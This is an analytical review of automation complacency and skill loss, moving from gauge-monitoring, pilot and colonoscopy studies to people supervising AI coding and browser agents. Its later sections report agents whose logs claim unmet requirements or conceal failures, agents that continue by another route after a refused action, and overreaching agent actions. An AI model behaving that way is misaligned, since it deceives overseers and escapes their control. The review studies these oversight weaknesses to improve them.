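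*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) includes an early account of what appears to be the same experiment, with figures for 18 non-pilots. In the first 40 minutes, all the groups detected about 35% of the automation's failures. After the manual spell, the two groups that had the option of taking over averaged about 62%. In the first ten minutes after the computer resumed the task, they detected about 60%, compared with roughly 30% for the others, but the gap then narrowed. Experienced pilots also improved after a manual spell, from a higher starting level.

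People chosen because they did badly tend to do better next time by chance alone, which makes the second group's improvement hard to interpret. But the group in which everyone took over improved about as much, so chance is not a good explanation for the whole effect.

In a follow-up, people took over the gauges twice, in the middle of the second and third sessions. They detected significantly more failures after these spells than before the first one. The researchers concluded that repeated manual spells can sustain the benefit. But the experiment lasted only about two hours, so it can't show whether the spells would still help people who had done them every day for a year.

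### Skill, attention or expectation

The ten minutes probably did not help by restoring a skill. The gauge task requires very little skill, and a regained skill should not have started fading within half an hour. In their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues also found no lasting loss when people took a task back after ten minutes of automation, so short periods of automation had not reduced their skill.

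A period of manual control might instead have renewed people's attention, as a telephone call did for Mackworth's volunteers. It might also have led them to expect more malfunctions and made them readier to report one. If the schedule was the same as in the 1993 experiments, they met 16 malfunctions in ten minutes of manual control, as many as the more reliable automated routine would have left to them in 80 minutes.

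Researchers could separate these explanations by giving one group a ten-minute break, a second group a manual spell with only two malfunctions, and a third group a manual spell with the full 16. If the break helped as much as the manual spells, renewed attention would be enough to explain the benefit. If only the spell with 16 malfunctions helped, expectation would be the better explanation.

Longer training doesn't seem to help. Singh, Singh and Saha (2007), in *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System*, gave 80 people either 30 or 60 minutes of training before an hour of testing on the same kind of task. The two groups detected 49% and 51% of the automation's failures, respectively. Based on the reported statistics, the effect of the extra training could be anywhere from an 8-point loss to an 11-point gain, so a modest benefit is possible, but not one near the 27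 points in the earlier experiment.

However, the computer was also monitoring the gauges during this training, so the extra half-hour gave people practice at supervising, not at doing the task by hand. Singh and colleagues cite an earlier study by Sharma and Singh that did give people extra manual training and also found no benefit. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency in novices or experts. If manual work helps in the middle of a watch but not before it, the benefit more likely comes from attention or expectation than from skill.

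*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) provides better evidence about expectation. Engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an aid that reported and diagnosed faults. They all first spent about four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. The researchers warned all of them that the aid could fail. While practising with the aid, half of the students met two faults that it did not report, and the others saw it work perfectly. The two groups should have been equally skilled because they had the same manual training. The researchers analysed results from 23 people.

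| Error in the test | Had met missed faults in practice | Had only heard a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second | 18% | 22% |
| Accepted a wrong diagnosis | About three in four | About three in four |

The students who had experienced missed faults also checked the system more often when nothing seemed to be wrong, making about 19 requests for information a minute compared with 14. The others caught up after a single miss in the test, presumably because most of them realised what had happened when conditions in the cabin became critical. The percentages are rough because each group had only about ten people, but the difference at the first miss is too large to attribute to chance.

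Experiencing missed faults did not make people less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. In an earlier study by the same laboratory, students who encountered wrong diagnoses during practice checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch more closely for unreported faults. People seem to learn which part of a machine can fail without becoming warier of the machine as a whole.

A fifth of those who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the information needed to reject it. Expecting a failure would not have helped them much, because they had already checked. They had to work out what the readings meant, and skill is more likely to matter for that.

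### What airline pilots keep and what they forget

Professional pilots are a better test of skill loss because they have had years to lose their skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, and all said they had received considerable training in flying by basic instruments. Eleven at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off to stay in practice, but only two also turned off the flight director, a display that tells the pilot how to move the controls. None practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer. Automation had therefore removed some kinds of practice almost completely and others only partly.

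The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. They had the most trouble with speed during a missed approach, when a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. They strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions with the flight director on, but on only 2 of 32 with it off. Lack of practice cannot explain this difference, because they practised least with the flight director off.

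The pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with the mental side of flying by hand, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work". To test whether pilots could recognise failed instruments, the researchers turned off the alerting system and introduced errors into the heading, altitude and airspeed readings. This task is very close to monitoring, so the pilots had most trouble with skills that a monitor needs.

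Nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, so some of the mental tasks may always have been harder for them. But a 1971 study found a similar pattern in pilots who stopped flying for four months. They retained their hand-eye skills well if they had learned them thoroughly, but their mental skills deteriorated significantly.

Casner and colleagues also found a link between performance on the mental tasks and how often pilots' minds wandered while the automation was flying. Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight about 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% when flying by hand without a flight director. The researchers suggested that pilots may keep their mental skills if they supervise the automation actively, for example by working out for themselves where the descent should start. If they are right, the loss of practice depends partly on how people supervise,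 as well as on how much the machine does.

*Flying the Needles* (2016) found clearer losses in hand flying. In the study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand with basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school did.

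The two studies' results may differ because they measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, whereas *Flying the Needles* measured average deviations from the correct path, which can reveal smaller losses. Bainbridge had expected fine adjustments in particular to suffer. However, airlines rather than researchers had assigned the pilots to long-haul or short-haul work, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

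For *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. They flew all five below the standard for a US airline transport pilot certificate, although according to the Flight Safety Foundation they believed they were still highly skilled. Pilots who hold that certificate must once have met the standard, so the results suggest that their skills had declined. Pilots who do not notice such a decline have little reason to seek extra practice.

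All 16 of Casner's pilots had learned to fly by hand before relying on automation. In Bainbridge's terms they were the first generation, so their results may overstate the skills of pilots who have used automation from the start.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected when the readings became inconsistent. The co-pilot who was flying took the controls at once, so the crew had noticed that the automation had stopped.

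He then raised the nose. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to nearly 38,000, lost speed and stalled. The icing had corrupted the speed readings for only about a minute. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The BEA found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable speed readings there. Ordinary flights could not make up for this, because the autopilot almost always flies the cruise. So when the crew had to take over in unusual conditions, they needed a skill they had hardly ever used. They were more like Bainbridge's later generation, who never had the chance to acquire the skill, than like people who had lost it.

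The equipment also made the stall harder to recognise. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became so low that the system rejected the data. It could start again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the right action appeared to bring the problem back.

The BEA also examined 13 other cases in which similar aircraft had lost their speed readings in cruise, and none ended in a crash. Those crews probably had little practice at high altitude either. Lack of practice can make a crash more likely, but it was evidently not enough to cause one on its own.

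### Finding growths without the AI

In August 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Learning to detect them takes long training. Four Polish centres began using an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. Doctors then worked with it on some dates and without it on others.

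The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI system arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The design leaves other explanations open, since the patients were different and there were no comparison centres without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier or more tired. In the later period, they found adenomas in only about 25% of patients even with the AI's help, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. That would be surprising if AI improves detection and nothing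 else about the patients or the work had changed.

The confidence interval is also about as wide as it would be if all 1,443 patients were independent. But each doctor examined many of them, so the true uncertainty is larger if the doctors differed much in how their detection changed.

Even if the decline was real, lack of practice is a weak explanation for it. The doctors still did 648 colonoscopies without AI, only 18% fewer than before. It seems unlikely that such experienced doctors lost their skill in three months because of so small a reduction. They may instead have become used to waiting for the system to mark a growth and searched less actively when it was off, which would lower detection without any loss of skill.

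Researchers could test this by withdrawing the AI and recording where the doctors look. If the cause was a habit, detection should recover within a few days as the doctors get used to searching for themselves again. If they had lost skill, recovery should be slower and depend on how many patients they examine.

### Skills that never form

Experiments with AI assistants can test the part of Bainbridge's argument about people who never learn to do the task by hand. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to write programs with a code library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without the assistant, those who had used it averaged 50% and the others 67%. Those who had used the assistant also had not finished the programs significantly faster.

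The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. People need this skill to check AI-written code, so using the assistant left the engineers less prepared to supervise it. Those who asked it to explain ideas learned more than those who let it do the work, though they may have been more motivated to begin with. The engineers took the quiz soon after a single short task, so the experiment does not show whether the gap would last.

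A larger experiment suggests that how help is given affects learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 1,000 high-school students practising mathematics in Turkey. Compared with students who had no chatbot, those with an ordinary one did better in practice but scored 17% lower in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Students who received hints still had to work out the solution, which supports Bainbridge's view that people acquire usable knowledge by doing the task.

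### Keeping people in practice

Bainbridge suggested that operators could control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Some operators would welcome this. She knew of an automated plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. The FAA recommends that airlines give pilots more opportunities to fly manually, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*.

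Manual work leads to more missed malfunctions when the machine does the task better. In the gauge task, a person who catches 75% of 16 malfunctions during ten minutes by hand misses four. If a routine catches 14 of the 16 and the person catches 35% of the rest, only about 1.3 are missed. If a manual spell raises the person's rate to 62%, about 0.8 are missed. Ten minutes by hand therefore add about 2.7 misses, and each ten minutes afterwards prevents about half a miss. The full benefit would have to last for 50 minutes to offset the added misses, and in the experiment it faded sooner.

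Periods of manual work are more worthwhile if the machine keeps checking while the person works. For example, a doctor could search the bowel for growths unaided and see the AI's marks only at the end of each section. She would get the practice, and the patient would still have the AI's protection. Manual work would also be more worthwhile if a missed automation failure did far more harm than an ordinary miss.

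Switching a task between manual and automatic control too often can also hurt performance. Preliminary results from another experiment in Morrison's collection suggested that people did worse the more times tracking switched between the two. Automation hurt their performance somewhat less when they chose when to switch.

Simulators are the obvious choice for skills that people cannot safely practise at work, such as recovering from a stall at high altitude. After the Air France accident, the BEA recommended regular manual flying exercises that included this kind of recovery. Bainbridge thought people could learn the basic behaviour of a process on a very simple simulator but needed a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. To prepare people for faults that develop over time, the simulator also has to show the changes as they happen.

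Trainers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted simulators to teach general ways of investigating a problem, using faults known to the trainer but not the trainee. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack. A pilot who always meets the same failure at the same point in an exercise may learn the exercise better than how to recognise the failure.

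Practice with deliberate failures is the easiest remedy for an operator who has the skill but has stopped looking. In Bahner and colleagues' study, experiencing just two faults that the machine missed produced a large improvement, although people were tested soon afterwards and the effect may not last for months. The practice also has to include each way the machine can fail, because experience with missed faults did not protect people from wrong diagnoses. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a working system if it were made to fail more often to keep them alert, a problem that staging the failures in training avoids.

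Different operators therefore need different remedies. Someone who expects the machine to be right may need only a few staged failures, but a pilot who can no longer tell which instrument is wrong needs repeated practice at identifying it. A newcomer who has never done the task by hand needs to learn it that way first, and a short period of manual work in each shift is unlikely to be enough.

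## People supervising AI agents

Many people now supervise automation from an ordinary desk by overseeing AI agents. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by planning and carrying out a series of actions, such as editing files, running commands or filling in web forms. The person overseeing it approves proposed actions, reads logs of completed ones and judges the finished work. Most research so far concerns programmers, who took up agents early and whose work researchers can check by running the code.

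Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025 about how they supervised AI agents. The developers set limits before the agent started and often worked out a plan with it. They rarely watched it work and did most of their checking afterwards. One said they read and approved every line, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes whose design did not matter. This fits the theory of ideal sampling, in which people should check less when mistakes matter less. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, and interviews cannot show how many errors the developers caught.

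### Code that passes its tests

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how many errors people catch. Thirty-six people who knew some Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the supplied tests, and a comment explained why. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the tests but broke one of the stated requirements. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

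Participants readily spotted the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The researchers traced where each attempt ended.

| How the attempt ended | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the supplied tests | 6 |
| Made further checks, but only general ones | 23 |
| Checked for a specific problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
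| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, nor would testing a cancelled charge. To find the mistake, a participant had to spot it in the code or think to test a charge with an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

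The comparison with older automation is weakest here. A volunteer watching an engine gauge knows where the pointer should be, so she can usually see a fault just by looking. In 34 of the 43 failures with silent defects, people supervising agents never produced any evidence of the fault, although most had checked something. They also had no ten-second limit. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on those where they fixed it, though the second figure includes repair time.

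The spacecraft experiment by Bahner and colleagues is a closer parallel. Some students in it accepted a wrong diagnosis after looking at all the information they needed to reject it. In both cases, the operator had to work out what would count as evidence of an error. Checking more often helps little if each check is unlikely to reveal the fault.

Participants also usually didn't realize when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Reviewers who are this confident have little reason to ask a colleague to check the result.

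The experiment may overstate or understate people's performance at work. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, which should have made participants more suspicious than they would be with a good agent. But one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. Detection rates ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

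Records from real scientific work are harder to interpret. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a lead AI agent and several subordinate agents in three experiments. The person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate agents' errors. Another agent may have caught the rest first, so these figures don't show how many the person would have missed. The lead agent also corrected the person in the third experiment. The person said that no data had been collected yet, and the agent checked the files and found that this was wrong.

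### Requests that come too often

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission by default before running commands or changing files. A coding agent can make dozens of these requests in an afternoon. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

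The largest experiment on such requests appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which explains why the company was replacing most approvals with an automated check. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

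The decline looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic did not report whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to see it late, part of the decline reflects differences between testers. Fatigue also cannot explain most of the misses, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session. They may not have been reading the requests, perhaps because nothing of their own was at risk in the test environment.

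Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in ordinary use, and suggests that many are clicking by reflex. The approval rate is poor evidence for this, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9%. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which Anthropic takes as a sign of closer scrutiny. But people may reject a plan because they want something different, whereas they usually have little reason to refuse a command that lists some files.

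A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approvals, which is a clearer sign that people find the requests a burden. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Yet people who approve less carefully may still be supervising in other ways. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic's usage data suggest that experienced users let more actions run automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

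Amazon has made a stronger claim with less evidence. In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told The Register that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, quotes him comparing them to hospital staff who stop responding to false alarms. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't measure how well people supervise agents. As Hembree points out, Amazon also sells services for running agents, and customers can run far more of them if nobody has to approve each step. Anthropic has a similar interest, though it published numbers that others can criticise.

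In military work, the operator's other duties may matter more than the number of requests. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) considers a submarine crew member who operates the combat system and also reviews an AI system's warnings about cyberattacks. It proposes estimating how busy the crew is from data the submarine already records, such as its depth, the number of nearby vessels and how often it changes course. When the estimate is high, the system would hold back less important warnings.

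This is a design for adaptive automation, and nobody has tested it on a crew. Its central claim is that such data can predict when people will review warnings badly, which Conklin and colleagues call a hypothesis. They also recognise that the design could make things worse, because an operator who sees fewer warnings may get used to approving whatever the system does. They would therefore keep every hidden warning for later inspection and regularly make the operator review some of them.

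### Whether code reviewers become careless

Developers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it is merged. Reviewers have more time than someone approving commands, and their comments leave a record. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used these records to follow 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests during 2025, covering 11,429 reviews.

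The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last. Reviewers' median response time rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers inspected the code less carefully as their backlogs grew.

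They acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved, which would justify approving more of it. They consider the fall in comments better evidence of carelessness, because a reviewer with good reason to trust the agent could still inspect its code as thoroughly as before. But comments mostly record what a reviewer finds, so an equally careful reviewer would write fewer of them if the code contained fewer mistakes.

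The researchers' comparisons help only a little in determining whether reviewers scrutinized agents less or the agents improved. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything, but this fits both explanations equally well. Reviewers who worked with several agents tended to become more approving of most of them. This counts against an improvement in just one agent, but all four of the main agents received updates that year, so they may all have improved.

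To separate the explanations, researchers need to know how many faults got through. Two studies looked at what happened after agents' changes went in, and neither found the damage one would expect from careless review:

- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared changes that reviewers had accepted. Those by agents were less likely than those by people to contain code that later caused a bug, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of the periods studied.
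- *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined one company. Developers were more likely to submit a bug fix in the week after an AI-written change, but they were also more likely to submit new features, by almost the same amount (p = 0.78 for the difference). They seem to have been busier in general.

Neither study is conclusive, because developers may give agents easier work and the second study could not link a fix to the change that made it necessary. Some evidence also suggests that people scrutinise agents' code more. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code than with human-written code. The same paper cites research showing that many agents' pull requests get no review at all. Reviewers may therefore be thorough with the changes they choose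 to examine while a growing number go unexamined.

### Reports the agent writes about itself

An overseer who was not watching an agent has to rely on a log of what it did, and a bad log is an ergonomic fault, like a bad display. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this problem, with 12 people in each. Participants worked with an agent that uses a web browser and describes its steps in text, with screenshots.

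In the first experiment, people supervised several tasks at once and complained that the logs were long and repetitive. They also missed small errors that made the result wrong. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another, the participant believed a log entry showing that the agent had added three items to a shopping basket, although the browser showed only two.

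The researchers then designed a better display. It listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, linked each one to the relevant screenshot, and marked requirements as met, unknown or contradicted. In the third experiment, every participant judged four results with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the results were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
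| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to identify a wrong result correctly | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong result (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the new display helped people find more errors. It could have missed a moderate benefit, because the sample was small and participants could look up the answers themselves. The rise in misplaced confidence is more worrying, though its size is equally uncertain.

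The ticks on the new display may have caused some of that confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green tick. The valve light at Three Mile Island had the same flaw, because it showed the command sent to the valve and not the valve's position. A tick based on independent evidence, such as the basket's contents, would give the overseer information she could not get from the log.

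A log can also mislead by leaving things out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that agents' reports can conceal failures. Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because the overseer has no claim to check against the evidence. If an agent cannot find last month's sales file and writes its summary without it, the summary may still read well, and she would notice the gap only if she knew the file should have been used. A required list of the inputs the agent used and those it could not find would make the gap easier to see, provided that software other than the agent compiled it.

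Requests for approval can be just as uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the system had approved actions automatically, often because users did not want to answer hundreds of requests. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, a command to run a set-up script looks routine, but the script could contain anything. An overseer who cannot see what a command will do has little basis for refusing it, even on the first request of the day. Because these are reports of harm, they cannot show how often such requests lead to trouble.

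### Judging work that someone else did

A person who oversees an agent does not know the work as well as if she had done it herself, and over time she may lose the skill she needs to judge it. The first effect is immediate. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that even a small change, such as a font size, had taken a long time because the agent had written the code. Another compared reviewing an agent's code to reading someone else's handwriting. When the agent makes a correction, it may also change other parts of the code, and the developer then has to review everything again.

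Programming skill seems to matter. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The exact percentages are unreliable because the beginner and advanced groups had only six or seven people each and participants rated their own skill. Still, the pattern suggests that people learn to check code by programming rather than by delegating the work to agents.

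The studies cited here don't show whether delegating makes skilled programmers worse, because none of them tested experienced overseers before and after months of delegation. One person in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues reported "getting rusty" at coding, but people can misjudge their own skills. The experiments on AI assistance and learning show that newcomers learn less when an assistant does the work, at least in the short term.

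Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless argue that overseeing agents damages the abilities it requires. Their argument closely follows Bainbridge's, except that the skills at risk are gathering evidence and considering alternatives. They add that companies often use people's reactions to train AI systems, so careless approvals could teach future agents that poor work is acceptable.

The position paper draws on other people's research, and some parts of its argument have more support than others. There is good evidence that overseers miss errors and take shortcuts. The evidence that AI use erodes skill comes largely from activities other than supervising agents, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Careless approvals may also feed back into training, which researchers could test by comparing agents trained on careful and careless reviews.

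A better test of skill loss would follow two groups of equally experienced programmers for a year. One would delegate nearly all of its coding to agents, and the other would write a fixed share by hand. Both would then look for silent defects in unfamiliar code without an agent's help. If the first group did worse, and a short reminder that agents make mistakes did not close the gap, lost skill would explain the result better than overconfidence would.

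### Fewer and better-chosen approvals

If too many requests make people careless, asking less often should help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of handling permission. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary, and seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying airport lounge access.

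One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to people to decide, including all seven that went too far. People in the third group first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approved every action | AI model chose the requests | Set their own rules |
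|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of requests | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People were not more careful when the agent asked them less often. The group that set its own rules did worst, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what the agent asked for. Setting the rules may have made them feel protected, but the experiment did not test this. Yan also assigned some later participants only to that group, so assignment to the groups was not completely random.

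Approving an action that nobody requested is not always a mistake. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action barely changes the result, since people with their own rules still approved 61% of the other excessive requests, compared with 32% in the group whose approval was needed for every action. A more serious limitation is that 18 requests are probably too few to cause fatigue, so the experiment cannot show whether cutting 500 requests to 50 would help.

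*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model, without human participants, to show that sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can make the system less safe. To illustrate with Anthropic's figures, suppose a reviewer refuses 17% of dangerous commands when she sees few requests and 5% when she sees many. If she sees every action, she stops 5 of 100 dangerous commands. If a filter lets most actions run without review but sends her 80 of the 100 dangerous ones, she stops about 14. Filtering helps as long as she sees more than about 29 of them, since 17% of 29 is roughly 5. But even with 80 sent to her, 86 dangerous commands still run, so a good filter is not enough if the reviewer refuses so few of the commands she sees.

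An automated check that blocks actions itself could do much better. In Anthropic's experiment, the company's check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so also requiring their approval would have raised the total by less than one percentage point. However, Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the check blocked in that experiment, and a check that stopped dangerous commands by blocking everything would be useless.

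Anthropic also compared sessions from ordinary use that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose between the two themselves, and an AI model graded the harm, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

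Another option is for the agent to ask for approval of its plan instead of each step. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of oversight with 48 people on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions when oversight centred on a plan, but people did not become correspondingly better at stopping the ones that still occurred. Planning together may therefore help mostly by preventing errors rather than by improving monitoring.

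An agent may still try to complete a task another way after a person refuses an action. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit. A rule that covers the outcome, such as "do not change this database", would be safer than a refusal that covers only one command.

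### Giving reasons and planting errors

Some designers would make reviewers explain each decision, hoping this will make them think harder. None of these experiments compared people who had to give reasons with people who did not. In the third experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants explained every judgement in writing and still got about a quarter of them wrong. They sometimes justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's approach was reasonable.

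Those participants gave their reasons after deciding, when it is easy to defend the choice. Asking for specific evidence beforehand might work better. In the refund task, for example, reviewers could be asked to name a requirement that the supplied tests did not cover and show a test of it. That would address the most common failure in the silent-defect experiment, which was checking only in general ways. But it would take time, and busy reviewers could learn to write something acceptable without thinking, or ask the agent to write it.

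Planting known errors has better support, at least as a way of measuring reviewers. Because Anthropic knew which commands were dangerous, it could determine that testers refused only 13.6% of them, whereas it could learn almost nothing from the 97% approval rate. But one planted error per person can only measure the detection rate of a group. Even with 20 planted errors, a reviewer who catches 10 could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

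People may also perform better after finding out about errors they missed. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. The number of people who made extra checks hardly changed, so the checks seem to have improved. Staged failures helped Bahner's students in a similar way. However, everyone received the feedback, so practice could explain some of the gain in Dissanayake's study.

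The effect may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the two. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and overall people did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one. If the pattern is real, planting an occasional error would be a poor way to keep reviewers alert, though it could still show that they had stopped looking.

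Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Airport screeners did well in tests partly because they recognised the inspectors and the imitation bombs, and code reviewers could likewise learn to recognise a standard set of planted bugs. It would be better to plant errors that agents have made, including plausible omissions, and to remove them automatically before they do harm.

### What European law requires

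Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit checks and some medical devices, so the article probably doesn't cover most coding agents. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Organisations that use high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

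None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them a few days beforehand. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices and lifts. Systems already on the market by the relevant date, other than those intended for public authorities, are covered only if their design later changes significantly.

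Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias, which is unusual in a law, but it does not set a share of errors that overseers must catch. An inspector can easily verify that a system has a stop button and a warning about overreliance. It is much harder to establish whether a recruiter would notice that the system had wrongly rejected a good candidate, because rejected candidates are never interviewed. An employer could test this by adding applications that experienced recruiters had already judged and counting how many of the system's mistakes the overseer corrected.
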